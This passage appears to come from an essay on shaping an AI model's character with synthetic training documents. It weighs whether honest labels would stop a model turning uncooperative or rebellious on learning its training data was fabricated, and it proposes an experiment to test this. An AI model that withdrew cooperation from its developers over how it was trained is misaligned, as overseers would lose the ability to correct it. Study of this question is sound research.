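Those who predict rebellion also assume that a model takes its character from stories, which is the mechanism they warn about. If it does, a developer could add stories in which an AI learns that some of its training data was synthetic and remains cooperative, though a model might see through these as well.

Variengien and the critics agree on one precaution, telling the model during training what the documents are for. This may not make the training much less effective. Slocum and colleagues used a more conspicuous notice, which called each text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and it reduced belief only in the least plausible claims. Those claims were about the outside world, however, and an honest label might have a different effect on stories meant to shape a character.

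Variengien would go further and avoid fabricated accounts of the world, relying instead on statements of principle like the constitution. Anthropic's practice is mixed, because it has also trained models on synthetic documents describing what Claude tends to be like. A commenter suggested giving more weight to real documents that encourage cooperation, but both sides suspect there are too few of them.

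With an honest label, the model would still have reasons to discount the articles as evidence, but it would have no lie to discover. To test whether that matters, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same stories, label them honestly for only one copy, and later tell both where the stories came from. If Variengien is right, the copy trained on unlabelled stories should become less cooperative after being told, and the difference should be larger in more capable models.
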